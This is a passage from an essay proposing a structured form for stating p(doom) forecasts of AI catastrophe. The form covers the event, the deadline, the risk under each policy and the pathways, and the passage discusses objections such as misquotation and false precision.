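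The line on the chance of each policy also states what adopting the policy would reveal about the circumstances. This matters because the risk if governments choose to sign a treaty can differ from the risk if somebody imposes one. A forecaster who thinks governments would sign only after a frightening accident should give both figures.

The 2 percent for misuse covers only the catastrophes that misuse causes first. Readers who want to know how many catastrophes involve misuse at all can see from the overlap that 2 percent may be too low.

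Forecasters who want other pathways could use the six analyzed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025): weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Forecasters who use this list still need a rule for classifying catastrophes that fit two categories, such as a cyberattack that starts a war.

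### One sentence for an interview

The whole form is too long to read out on television, so the same forecaster could say, "I think there's about a 9 percent chance that AI wipes us out or permanently takes control by 2050, but more like 12 percent if governments do nothing new and 2 percent with a strong treaty."

The sentence keeps the event and the deadline next to the main number, so a short clip is more likely to include them. It leaves out the pathways, the range and the independent impression. An interviewer can ask about these, and a reader can look them up if the forecaster has published the form.

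One objection is that hardly anybody will fill in a form with a dozen lines, since most people give a p(doom) because somebody asked them on a podcast. The form also gives journalists more numbers to misquote, and they changed the number, the deadline and the speaker when they reported Evan Hubinger's one-sentence estimate. A headline writer could take the 12 percent from this form and leave out "if governments do nothing new".

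That is a good reason not to expect everyone to fill in the form. It makes more sense for people and organizations whose estimates influence laws or large budgets, such as government advisers, research institutes and the heads of AI companies. They would need to fill it in perhaps once a year, and could point to it when asked for their p(doom).

A more serious worry is that a detailed form makes guesses look like measurements. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that p(doom) already hides vague intuitions behind a "facade of quantification". The form could make this worse. No forecaster knows that the overlap between their pathways is 1.7 percent rather than 1 or 3, and three sums that all come to 9 show only that the arithmetic is consistent.

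The line for confidence helps a little, but forecasters should also leave a line blank or write "don't know" when they have no view on it. Someone who has never thought about how misuse and war overlap can still give a useful total. Every forecaster should fill in the event and the deadline. After those, the risk under different policies is probably worth the most effort, because a government needs it to choose a policy and a reader can't work it out from the total.
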